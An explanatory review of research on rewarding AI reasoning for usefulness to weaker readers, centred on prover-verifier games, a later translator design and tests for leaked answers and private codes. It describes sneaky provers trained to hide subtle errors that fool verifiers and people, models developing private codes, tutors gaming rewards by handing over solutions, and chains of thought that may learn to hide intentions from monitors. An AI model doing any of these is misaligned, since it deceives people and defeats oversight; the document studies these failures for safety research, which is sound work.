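# Training AI reasoning to be useful to a weaker reader: does it become clearer, or only fitted to that reader?

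## What a reward for helping a weaker reader can select for

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large body of human writing to predict which words are likely to come next, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Current models usually write out their working before they answer a hard problem. This working is called a chain of thought, and a recorded example of it, which a researcher can show to another model, is called a reasoning trace.

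Much of the training behind this reasoning is reinforcement learning. The model makes an attempt, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts so that well-rewarded attempts become more likely. As *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) explains, the model isn't given the right output for each step, so it has to infer from the reward which of its choices deserved credit. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) give the standard reward for mathematics, which combines credit for a final answer that matches the known one with a term for correct formatting. It doesn't measure the quality of the working in between.

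In distillation, a teacher model solves problems and a student model trains directly on the text the teacher wrote. For small models, this takes less compute than reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (Cetin, Zhao and Tang, 2025) explains that it also often works better, because a small model that never reaches a correct answer never gets a reward, which leaves reinforcement learning with no signal to learn from.

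### A writer, a reader and a reward

A reasoning trace can be useful to others besides the model that wrote it. Student models train on traces, and monitors, which are models that read another model's reasoning to predict or judge its behaviour, search them for mistakes and misconduct. Researchers have therefore begun to reward reasoning for its usefulness to others. In their methods, a writer produces text about a problem, and a reader that is weaker in some respect tries to use it. The writer then receives a reader reward, which is based on the reader's success and makes up all or part of the writer's total reward. Papers call the writer a prover, teacher or generator, and the reader a verifier, student or receiver.

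The reader may have to judge a finished solution, continue an unfinished one, or learn from the text. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, for example, a smaller model takes over the writer's reasoning at a random point and has to finish the problem. Text that suits one job can fail at another, because a judge needs enough detail to catch an error, while a learner needs something that carries over to other problems. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared readers given an explanation with small student models trained on explanations. For one type of explanation, which listed the important parts of the input in a fixed template, the gains in the two settings were only weakly or even negatively correlated.

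"Weaker" also has several meanings. The reader may be a smaller model. It may have less information, as in the work of Cetin and colleagues, where the teacher they trained has the worked solution in its prompt and the student does not. Or the reader may have little time, like the people in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), who had 45 seconds per solution. A result for one kind of weak reader need not hold for another, because an uninformed reader may need only a missing fact, while a very small model may be unable to check a hard step however well it is explained.

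The goal of such training is usually called legibility, meaning how well a reader can follow a text and spot its errors. Researchers measure it in incompatible ways. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, found that some definitions depend on whether a weak checker can catch bad answers, and others on whether a person can follow the text, sometimes with an AI judge in place of the person. A claim that a text is legible therefore means little unless the reader and the measurement are specified.

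### Three ways to raise the reward

A writer can raise a reader reward by reasoning more clearly, setting out the steps and filling the gaps so that the reader succeeds by following them. It can also leak the answer, which means stating or implying it without showing how to reach it. Roytburg and colleagues give the extreme case of a trace that consists only of the sentence "the answer is 5". This trace is as short as possible and has no repetition, but most people would not call it reasoning. The writer can also use a private code, which is text that is informative to one model or model family but not to other competent readers.

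To compare the three kinds of text a writer can offer, suppose that readers solve 30% of a set of problems unaided.

| Text (all figures invented) | Reader used in training | A second model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Clear reasoning | 80% | 78% | 75% |
| Leaked answer | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Private code | 90% | 32% | 30% |

A reader given the leaked answer learns nothing from it and scores 30% again on a fresh problem with no text to copy from. But the reward depends only on the first column of figures, where the leak ranks first, the code second and the clear text last. Subtracting the unaided 30% from each figure doesn't change that order.

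The ranking matters because group relative policy optimisation, a common training algorithm, compares each text with others the writer produced for the same problem. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each text's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes texts with a positive result more likely and texts with a negative result less likely. The three invented texts have a mean reward of 88.3 and a standard deviation of 6.2, so the leaked answer gets +1.1, the code +0.3 and the clear text −1.3. Training on this group would make the clear text less likely, although it more than doubled the reader's success.

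A reward can reinforce a leak or a code only after the writer happens to produce one, so a ranking alone is not enough to predict what training will select. Leaks turn out to be easy to produce by chance. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor model in conversation with a simulated student, which then retried the same problem with the conversation still in view. When the tutor was rewarded only for the student's success, it gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, up from 29.3% before training. The student's solve rate rose by 36.2 percentage points, compared with 11.3 with the untrained tutor, so the training succeeded by the measure being rewarded. The strongest penalty they tested for bad teaching cut the leaks to 5.4% and the student's improvement to 21.2 points. Some of the lost improvement was probably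 copying rather than learning.

Leakage is not always a fault, since even a complete proof ends with its conclusion. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that explanations written by people give away the answer about 85% of the time in one well-known collection and about 97% in another. Leakage becomes a problem when the answer is the only part of the text that helps the reader.

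Private codes appeared earlier in research on models that learn to communicate with each other. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) found that models that had already learned natural language could drift far from it when they were rewarded only for task success. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) tested how well people understand a private code. A speaker model described one of two pictures, and a listener had to pick the right one. When the speaker and listener learned together from scratch, using a vocabulary of 100 meaningless symbols, they succeeded on 98% of the difficult pairs. People who received the same messages scored 50%, which is chance.

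Lazaridou and colleagues also found a private code that is much harder to spot than strings of arbitrary symbols. They restricted a speaker model to captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When training adjusted only the choice of caption, the listener model scored 88% and people scored 92%. When training also adjusted the parts of both models that process the pictures, the listener's score rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. One message was "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People could only guess, but the listener chose correctly because training had given the message a further meaning that the words do not have in English.

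In that case, the speaker and listener had adapted to each other. Many reader rewards avoid this by freezing the reader, which helps, but the writer can still fit its text to the frozen reader's habits. Lazaridou and colleagues trained several speakers against a frozen listener. One design scored 80% with that listener and 68% with people. Another, which picked whole sentences from the output of an unaltered captioning model, scored 88% and 87%. How far the writer can depart from ordinary language seems to matter about as much as whether the reader can learn.

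### Four tests

The most direct check for a private code is a **reader swap**, which means giving the same text to a reader that took no part in training. In the invented example, the coded text's score drops from 90% to 32%, while the clear text's score hardly changes. Similarly, one of the picture-describing speakers of Lazaridou and colleagues scored 94% with the listener it had trained with, but 71% with a listener that had learned separately from human captions. It also scored 71% with people, so the swap accurately predicted the human result.

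A leaked answer and a persuasive mistake can both pass a test that swaps in a different reader. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave several models the same reasoning about medical calculations, and agreement between their answers rose from 25% to 66%, but part of that rise was agreement on wrong answers. The test also depends heavily on which substitute is used. Two models from one family might share a code, while a very weak substitute might fail on clear text. For this reason, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) used students of varied design in *Evaluating Explanations*. Their extreme example of a cheat was an "explanation" that transmits all the teacher's internal parameters, which is useless to a student built differently.

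**Removing the answer.** To find out whether a reader is merely copying, researchers take the answer away and see how much of the benefit remains. Pal and colleagues had a separate model delete explicit statements of the answer. Roytburg and colleagues showed readers only the part of each trace that came before the answer's first appearance. Hase and colleagues left the text intact and corrected the score. They first measure the gain from each explanation:

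gain = (1 if the reader is right with the problem and the explanation, else 0) − (1 if the reader is right with the problem alone, else 0)

They then split the explanations into those that leak the answer, meaning the reader can name it from the explanation alone, and those that don't. The score is the mean of the two groups' average gains. A writer cannot raise it just by leaking more often, because the leaking group always counts for half.

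Deleting the answer from a text removes it only where it is explicit. The text can still leave the reader one trivial subtraction from the answer, or contain the answer in a code that the deleting model would not recognise. A stricter version gives the reader a new problem without the text. Pruthi and colleagues let students see explanations during training but not during the test. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) used the same idea in a tutor's reward. The simulated student attempts a variant of the problem and can see its own side of the conversation but not the tutor's.

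Testing the student on a new problem should make it pointless for the tutor to hand over the solution, but the tutor still often did so. Macina and colleagues had added two pass-or-fail rules, one against factual errors and one against handing over the solution. The tutor handed over the solution in 31% of conversations with the rules and 61% without them. The student's gain on the new problem was nearly identical (0.25 and 0.23, on a scale where 1 means that the student closed the whole gap to a perfect score). Handing over the solution neither helped nor hurt that score much, so training on the score alone did not discourage it. The comparison rests on one training run per condition at one model size, but it suggests that a good score on new problems does not reveal how the writer behaved.

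**Rewording the text.** A paraphrase changes a text's form but keeps its meaning, so any drop in the reader's performance should measure how much the reader relied on form. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) states this as a conjecture, and the argument assumes that a reader's response is the sum of separate parts for meaning and form. In the invented example, if the code depended on word choice, paraphrasing would lower the reader's performance from 90% towards 30%. A leaked answer would survive paraphrasing, and a code like the one behind "Mike has a hat" might too, because if the signal is which fact the speaker mentions, "Mike is wearing a hat" would probably work just as well.

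The choice of paraphraser also matters. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model that preferred dolphins paraphrased sentences, and a student model trained on the paraphrases. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the sentences had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when they described dolphins as vicious. Paraphrases of the hostile sentences by a neutral model had no significant effect. A faithful paraphrase can therefore carry a signal from the model that produced it, so the writer or a closely related model is a poor choice of paraphraser.

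Only a trial in which people have to use the text shows directly that it benefits them. Lazaridou and colleagues had people play the picture game, with 400 judgements per speaker. Pal and colleagues instead asked 15 researchers to rate how clear the reasoning was and how confident they were that they had understood it, because many participants lacked the medical knowledge to use it. Such ratings record impressions, and a smooth but wrong argument can also make a good impression. Trials that measure performance are expensive and therefore small. Pruthi and colleagues point to an earlier study in which each person learned from only 16 or 32 examples, too few to distinguish many of the methods being compared.

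People copy a leaked answer as readily as models do, so human trials also need fresh problems. Poor human scores may come from a private code, specialist content or a short time limit. Testing a second model from another family on the same text helps to narrow down the cause. If that model also fails, a private code becomes the more likely explanation. If it succeeds, the text may be too hard for the people who read it.

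## A game in which a small model checks a large model's solutions

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large language model to write maths solutions that a much smaller model could check. They then asked people, who had played no part in the training, to check the solutions under a time limit. This tested whether solutions written for a small model were also clear to humans. People judged the large model's solutions more accurately as its training went on, which suggests that a reward from one weak reader can produce text that is clear to others. When the reward depended only on convincing the small model, the team found no significant benefit to people.

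### Provers and verifiers

The method comes from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier that a claim is true. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) explains that, under reasonable assumptions, these exchanges let the verifier solve many more kinds of problem than it could alone, with only a limited chance of being misled.

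*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a training game between two neural networks, a prover and a verifier. The verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover earns reward for getting the verifier to answer yes, whether or not that is correct. They therefore cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no.

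Checkability requires the verifier to be both complete and sound. It is complete if some prover can always get it to answer yes when the true answer is yes, and sound if no prover can get it to answer yes when the true answer is no. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that always answers yes is complete and one that always answers no is sound.

In one toy experiment by Anil and colleagues, two networks had to determine the colour of a small plus sign in a grid of red and blue squares. The prover saw the whole picture, while the verifier could examine only part of it. The prover learned to send a location, and the verifier learned to look there. If the plus was the wrong colour, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it. To test whether the verifier could be fooled, Anil and colleagues froze it and went on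 training the prover against it. Every yes from the verifier was still correct, and 99% were correct when they optimised the messages directly.

They also trained a verifier with a prover that always cooperated. Under the same two attacks, none of that verifier's yes answers were correct. A reader trained only on helpful text gets no practice at checking it, so its success in training is poor evidence that the text can be checked. Anil and colleagues warn that a verifier can also score well by spotting a prover's "tell", a feature of the messages that happens to go with the right answer. Such a tell is a private code, and it can arise without being planned.

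The outcome also depends on the order in which the players commit to their strategies. If the prover has to commit first, its best choice is to send uninformative messages, because the verifier would adapt to any informative pattern. If the verifier knows the problem before it commits, it can settle on the right answer and ignore the prover. If both commit at once, they can get stuck where the verifier ignores all messages and the prover has no reason to send good ones. Anil and colleagues proved that these failures disappear when the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem, and the prover then responds as well as it can.

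### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to written solutions of grade-school word problems. Their verifier reads a problem and a proposed solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The prover and verifier both came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute. The team first trained both models lightly on mathematical text, including human-written proofs and derivations. They added 100,000 synthetic problems from ChatGPT to a standard set, then trained the verifier on half of the total and the prover on the other half.

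They also adapted the two definitions. Completeness now means that a prover trying to help always writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover in the same model family. They looked for approximate versions of both, since a neural network is unlikely to meet either perfectly.

At the start of each round, the team discards the previous verifier and trains a new one from a fresh copy of the original small model. The training solutions come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, and half of them are correct. Given a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, the verifier learns to score the correct one higher.

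The large model then restarts from its original state and trains by reinforcement learning against the new verifier. For each problem, the prompt randomly assigns it one of two roles. In the helpful role, the reward favours solutions that are correct and convincing to the verifier. In the sneaky role, the prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and the reward favours solutions that are incorrect and convincing. In the main experiment, the round ended when the verifier scored wrong solutions from the sneaky role as high as right ones from the helpful role. Those wrong solutions are added to the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same kind of flaw should no longer convince it.

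This design removes much of the benefit of leaking the answer, because every solution already includes one and the verifier must decide whether it is right. A private code is also harder to maintain than it would be between two cooperating models. If the helpful prover started every correct solution with a phrase that the verifier had learned to associate with correct solutions, the sneaky prover could add the same phrase to wrong ones, and the next verifier would learn to ignore it. Features that are hard to reproduce in wrong solutions, such as steps that follow from one another, should survive several rounds. But the game eliminates a misleading cue only if the sneaky prover finds it and copies it.

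Whether it does so depends on the details of the reward, and Kirchner and colleagues tried three versions. The first, the signed relative convincingness reward, measures each solution's score relative to the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. A solution with an above-average score receives that relative score if it fits the role and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Any other solution receives −1. The second, the correctness-gated reward, gives solutions that fit the role the verifier's score and all others −2. The third has no roles and uses only the verifier's score. The table applies all three to an invented batch of four solutions with an average score of zero, with the prover in the helpful role for the first two.

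| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed relative reward | Correctness-gated reward | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, convincing | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Incorrect, convincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect, unconvincing | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

The signed relative reward worked best. Under it, a correct solution that fails to convince the verifier earns no more than an incorrect one that also fails, so the prover cannot do well just by being correct. Training went less well with the correctness-gated reward, which puts correctness first (or incorrectness, for the sneaky prover). The sneaky prover should need more training each round to fool the verifier, but with this reward the amount did not rise consistently.

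The team attributed this to the two roles drifting into different styles. They tested the explanation by training a very small model to tell helpful from sneaky solutions. With the signed relative reward, this model was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to guessing throughout the last. With the correctness-gated reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart. A verifier trained on such text can separate right from wrong by recognising which role wrote it, without checking any of the steps. Anil and colleagues had warned about this kind of giveaway, and it appeared even though the game includes an adversary. The team did not run a human trial with the correctness-gated reward, so nobody knows whether the solutions were also harder for people to check.

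### What the theorem guarantees

Kirchner and colleagues support the method with a proof, their Theorem 1. It concerns an idealised game in which the verifier commits first, the prover gives its best response, and the prover can be any fixed rule that assigns solutions to problems. Write v for the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, and q for whether the solution fits the prover's role (1 if it does, 0 if not). The prover's reward r must satisfy two conditions:

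r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

A solution that fits the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among those that fit, more convincing solutions get higher rewards. Under these conditions, the game is at an equilibrium exactly when the verifier and the helpful prover are complete and sound.

If the pair is complete and sound, the verifier makes no errors, the helpful prover already has the highest possible reward, and the sneaky prover can't gain by submitting any wrong solution, so the pair is an equilibrium. Now suppose instead that the pair is an equilibrium. Because some verifier makes no errors, a verifier that commits first and chooses well also makes none. If it would give an incorrect solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover would do better by submitting that solution, and the verifier would then make an error.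 This contradiction shows that the pair is sound, and a similar argument shows that it is complete.

The step to examine is the claim that some verifier makes no errors. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, prove a closely related theorem and name the verifier in question, a perfect classifier. One way to be a perfect classifier is to solve the problem independently and compare answers:

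v = 1 if the final answer in the solution equals the correct answer, and 0 otherwise

This verifier satisfies both conditions because it accepts every correct solution and rejects every incorrect one, but it ignores the reasoning. A prover would get the same reward for a clear explanation, a page of nonsense or a bare "Answer: 45", as long as the number was right. The theorem therefore guarantees that a prover cannot get a wrong answer accepted, but not that its solution is clear. The theorem also treats a solution as correct whenever the final answer is correct, even if the steps are faulty.

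Kirchner and colleagues assume elsewhere that the verifier can't solve the problems alone, and Hammond and Adam-Day make this a formal requirement of the game. That would exclude a verifier that compares the prover's answer with its own, but the prover's text could still be unclear to anyone else. In the picture game, the verifier needed the prover's message and could not be fooled by it, but the message was a list of numbers that only that verifier could read as a location, so a person would have had to learn the code first.

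The theorem also doesn't cover the reward that worked in training. The signed relative reward violates its first condition because, as the table shows, the incorrect but convincing solution gets −0.5 and the correct but unconvincing one gets −1. The correctness-gated reward essentially meets both conditions but trained worse. Kirchner and colleagues note that training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium efficiently. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) found that the models in a related game between a prover and an estimator settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

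The guarantee is fragile even in theory. Hammond and Adam-Day show that the earlier one from Anil and colleagues fails once the restrictions on the two players' strategies are relaxed. People are even further from an ideal verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may misjudge even a check that the procedure prescribes. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the game produces clear text.

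### What people could check

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same large model with a reward for correct answers alone. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible while still reaching the right answer. Contractors judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than those from the starting model. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the contractors made nearly twice as many errors. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

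In the main human study, 75 contractors had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was valid, without scratch paper or a calculator, and had to guess if they ran out of time. The instructions told them to judge the whole solution and to be lenient about language. They never learned whether their judgements were right, and none worked for more than four hours in total, which limited both learning and fatigue. The team assigned solutions at random and gave each person a balance of correct and incorrect ones from each model. After excluding four contractors who did no better than chance, the team had 15,983 judgements.

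The balance between correct and incorrect solutions helps distinguish clarity from persuasion. If the solutions had only become more convincing, people would have accepted more of the wrong ones and their accuracy would not have improved. But to get both kinds of solution for each problem, the team had to drop every problem that a model always got right or always got wrong in 128 attempts. This removed about a third of the problems in each round, so the results apply to problems that were moderately difficult for the model.

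People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds. By the end, they judged them about as accurately as the starting model's solutions, and the prover was solving many more problems. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The starting model gives two brief lines of arithmetic. The final prover states Aliya's age, uses it to work out Shawna's and then the father's, and restates each relationship just before using it.

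The game's final solutions were clearer than those from its early rounds and much clearer than those from correctness-only training, but only as legible as those of the starting model, which had learned from human derivations. Part of the advantage over correctness-only training may simply be that such training moved the model further from its human-like starting point. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped that training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, but they had no principled rule for when to stop. The study also has no comparison at equal accuracy. However, legibility and accuracy rose together over the rounds of the game, whereas legibility fell as accuracy rose in correctness-only training, which counts against this explanation.

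The main study also covers only the helpful prover's unintentional mistakes. The abstract reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, but this comes from a pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. The contractors judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the trend, and the team describes the pilot as potentially flawed.

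The trend is still plausible, because the sneaky solutions changed over the rounds. An early one that the verifier scored highly was a rambling essay on the meaning of the word "lemonade", which no attentive person would accept. In a later one about painting rooms, almost every step was sound, but 1,150 divided by 400 was given as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the characters bought four gallons of paint instead of three. When the team had GPT-4 rate short portions of each solution, the average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed very low, which fits a single error in otherwise valid work. People with 45 seconds and no calculator could easily miss such an error. The training that makes the verifier more robust therefore probably also teaches the sneaky model to deceive people.

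### The legibility tax

The helpful prover's gains come with a loss of accuracy. According to Kim and Lee, it solves about 60% of problems, compared with 80% after correctness-only training. OpenAI says it achieves half the improvement that training for correctness gives, which would put the starting model at about 40%. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax.

Some of the loss in accuracy may come from requiring the prover to find the answer and present it in the same chain of thought. Trying several approaches helps a model find an answer, but a reader who has to check the result would rather see one. Kirchner and colleagues therefore think their estimate of the loss may be too pessimistic, and suggest having one model solve the problem and another write the explanation.

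The two roles may also interfere with each other. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same network with different prompts, and the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, while the sneaky prover was learning to produce wrong solutions. The team suggests the shared weights as a possible cause. If so, part of the tax comes from this implementation rather than from writing clearly.

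Kim and Lee also object to how Kirchner and colleagues define completeness. The definition requires the prover to be correct on every problem, which mixes ability with clarity. A model could fail half of its problems and still write solutions to the others that are easy to check. Kim and Lee's version requires only that the verifier accept correct solutions.

A reproduction of the original game with openly available models used Llama-2-7b-chat as the prover and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. The game lost more accuracy relative to correctness-only training than it had in the original. The starting model solved 9.6% of the test problems. Correctness-only training raised this to 57.0%, while the game raised it to 22.3%, about a quarter of the gain. As in the original, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall partway through training.

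Their reproduction differed from the original in several ways. For instance, they sped up training by giving the sneaky prover the correct answer to avoid. They ended the game in the fourth round because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one's scores. They also suggest that another main cause of the tax could be that their prover couldn't reason privately before writing its solution. The experiment confirms that the game can reduce accuracy, but the size of the loss evidently depends a great deal on the set-up. Without a human study, it can't show whether people could check the resulting solutions.

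### How weak the reader should be

Kirchner and colleagues varied the size of the verifier but not the prover. Training followed much the same course for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, though the larger ones were harder to fool. The team attacked each verifier with separately trained sneaky provers, using each of the three rewards. After the first round of the game, no attack found a weakness within 8,000 training steps in a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Two of the three attacks still succeeded against the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute until the fourth round.

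At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and the provers it produced were inaccurate and hard to read. Given the problem about Shawna's father, one wrote many sentences about defining "useful concepts" and "useful notations", switched from ages to dollars and answered 385. The team suggests that a reader this weak may be unable to verify a solution. If it can't follow correct reasoning, it scores solutions on something else, and the prover learns to produce that instead.

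At the other extreme, a verifier equal in size to the prover did not become more robust from round to round, and the resulting prover was accurate but its solutions were poorly legible. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the verifier has difficulty becoming robust because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model very like itself. The verifier that compares answers suggests another possible explanation, which is that a reader as capable as the writer could solve many of these problems alone. It would then have little need for the working, and the writer would gain little by making it readable. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

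The evidence for both failures is weaker than the evidence for the success with the thousandth-size verifier. The human data for the equal-sized verifier come from the flawed pilot, and for the smallest verifier the paper offers sample text and training curves but no human judgements. The team tuned the mix of old and new solutions in the verifier's training data only at the thousandth size and used the same mix for the others. They say they cannot rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause of the failures. The results reasonably suggest that the reader should be much weaker than the writer but still able to follow the subject, though the limits on how weak or strong the reader can be could well differ for harder problems or better-tuned training.

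### When the only reward is to convince the reader

The third reward is the verifier's score alone, so it depends only on the reader's judgment and not on whether the solution is correct. The prover has no assigned role. Kirchner and colleagues call this version iterative goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The verifier still learns from known answers. In each round, the prover trains against it until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions are correct, by which point it has found ways to get high scores for wrong answers. Solutions from throughout the round then go into the next verifier's training data.

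By some measures this also worked. For most verifier sizes, the prover generally took longer in later rounds to find a weakness in the verifier, and verifiers became better at picking correct solutions out of a mixed set. But when the team showed people solutions from three successive rounds of training with a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, human accuracy did not differ significantly between rounds.

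If this holds up, approval from a weak reader is not enough to make text clearer to people, even when the reader keeps learning from its mistakes. The game that did help people also had a reward that took correctness into account and an opponent whose job was to write convincing errors. The comparison removed both at once, so we can't tell from it which one mattered.

The evidence for the null result is thin, however. It comes from the same pilot as the human results for sneaky solutions, which had only ten contractors and could easily have missed a modest improvement. The contractors also saw the rounds in order, so fatigue could have cancelled out an improvement. The solutions came from the end of each round, when the prover had often been trained to the point of exploiting the verifier, and solutions from earlier in training might have been clearer. Kirchner and colleagues conclude only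 that they lack enough evidence that this version improves human legibility.

### Later tests of the game

Hammond and Adam-Day tried several versions of the game on a task harder than grade-school maths. The verifier had to decide whether a Python program met a written specification. For each problem they took two working programs and inserted a subtle bug into one of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, and both went through eight rounds of training.

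Every version gave a modest improvement over a verifier trained without a prover. The largest improvement, about 11%, came from versions in which the verifier could question one or two provers over several messages, which the one-message game of Kirchner and colleagues doesn't allow. But a later change to the training procedure considerably raised the accuracy of the verifier trained alone, so the original comparison probably overstated the benefit of the provers. The results measure the verifier's accuracy, and no person read the messages.

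Hammond and Adam-Day also cite less encouraging research on question answering, in which training models to persuade a judge made the judge more accurate when two models argued opposite sides, but not when a single model argued one side. Kirchner and colleagues describe their game as closer to the single-model case, because the verifier never sees the helpful and sneaky solutions together. Their positive result may depend on the subject, since a maths solution contains steps that a reader can check directly. They tested only one dataset, which they describe as relatively easy, with fairly standardised solutions and a known answer to every training problem. Neither Hammond and Adam-Day nor Kim and Lee repeated the human trial, so the evidence that the game helps people comes from those 75 contractors and that one dataset.

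## A separate model that rewrites finished solutions for a weaker checker

Kirchner and colleagues had a safety reason, besides the accuracy it might preserve, for leaving one model's working alone and having a second model write the explanation. Rewarding a chain of thought directly may teach a model to hide its intentions, which would make cheating harder for a monitor to catch. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model rewarded only for its final answers has no direct incentive to make its working look good. Such models often write openly in their working that they are about to cheat, so a monitor can catch them.

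Kim and Lee built a second model of this kind, a translator, which removed almost all of the loss in accuracy. It is much less certain that the translator made the solutions clearer, because no one has tested them on people.

### One solver, two translators and a verifier

Kim and Lee train a solver by reinforcement learning to reach correct answers, then freeze it. A translator takes the problem and the solver's solution and writes a new version, which the verifier, again a smaller model, scores. As in the original game, one network plays two roles under different prompts. The faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. The sneaky translator has to convince the verifier of a wrong answer, and it is given the correct one so that it can avoid it without solving the problem.

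The solver and translators were Llama-2 models and the verifier was a smaller Qwen2 model, as in their reproduction of the original game. Training ran for eight rounds, and the translator and verifier both started afresh in each round. The verifier trained on text from every round so far, with each round weighted twice as heavily as the one before.

The earlier theorem required a helpful prover that is never wrong, but Kim and Lee's holds for any fixed solver, however often it makes mistakes. The game is at an equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts every correct translation and rejects every wrong solution. If the solver were right on 57% of problems, the ideal verifier would accept its translated answers on those and reject the rest. This is a more realistic aim, because people mostly need to check models that make mistakes. But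 like the earlier theorem, theirs does not guarantee clarity, since a verifier that only compares answers satisfies it.

### The translator's reward

For each solver solution and role, the translator writes four versions. Kim and Lee rescale the verifier's scores within each group of four to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Write v′ for a version's rescaled score and c for whether the solver was right (1 if so, 0 if not). Let q be 1 if the version fits its role, meaning that its answer matches the solver's (faithful) or is wrong (sneaky), and 0 otherwise. The reward R is then:

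R = −2 if q = 0, or if v′ ≤ 0

R = v′ if q = 1, v′ > 0 and the role is sneaky

R = (2c − 1) × v′ if q = 1, v′ > 0 and the role is faithful

A version that breaks its role or is no more convincing than average gets the flat penalty. Above the average, the sneaky translator's reward rises with how convincing its version is, and so does the faithful translator's when the solver was right. When the solver was wrong, 2c − 1 equals −1, so the faithful translator loses points for being convincing. Without this change of sign, both translators would be rewarded for the same thing whenever the solver was wrong.

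The change of sign deters less than it seems to. The table shows a hypothetical group of four versions by the faithful translator, all of which keep the solver's answer.

| Rescaled score v′ | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| −0.8 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.0 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver was wrong, a version slightly more convincing than average earns the highest reward, and the most convincing version still earns more than the two unconvincing ones. The same is true of any group of four, since no rescaled score in it can exceed about 1.73. The reward therefore discourages the translator from making the strongest possible case for a wrong answer, but does not encourage it to leave the mistake easy to see. The reward also violates the theorem's conditions, which require that a more convincing version that fits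 its role always earn more.

### Accuracy with and without the translator

Kim and Lee tested the system on 1,024 problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged collection of grade-school math word problems. The solver with its translator got 56.9% right, almost the same as the solver alone (57.0%) and far more than their reproduction of the original game (22.3%). On a test set of the same size, the translator's final answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time.

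Most of this result follows from the design. The translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and tells the translator to end with it, so the translator can keep the solver's accuracy by copying a number. A program that put the solver's answer after meaningless text would score 57.0%. The experiment does show that training the translator to be convincing didn't lead it to change answers, which was a risk. In the ordinary game, the helpful prover's accuracy fell partway through training, whereas the translator's agreement with the solver rose towards 100% and stayed there.

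The gap between 56.9% and 22.3% probably exaggerates the benefit of using a separate model. The translator starts from a complete worked solution, while the prover in the reproduction could not reason before writing its proof. A fairer comparison would use a single model that reasons privately first and receives the verifier's reward only for the proof it then writes. If that model also scored about 57%, the gain would be due to the private reasoning rather than the separate model.

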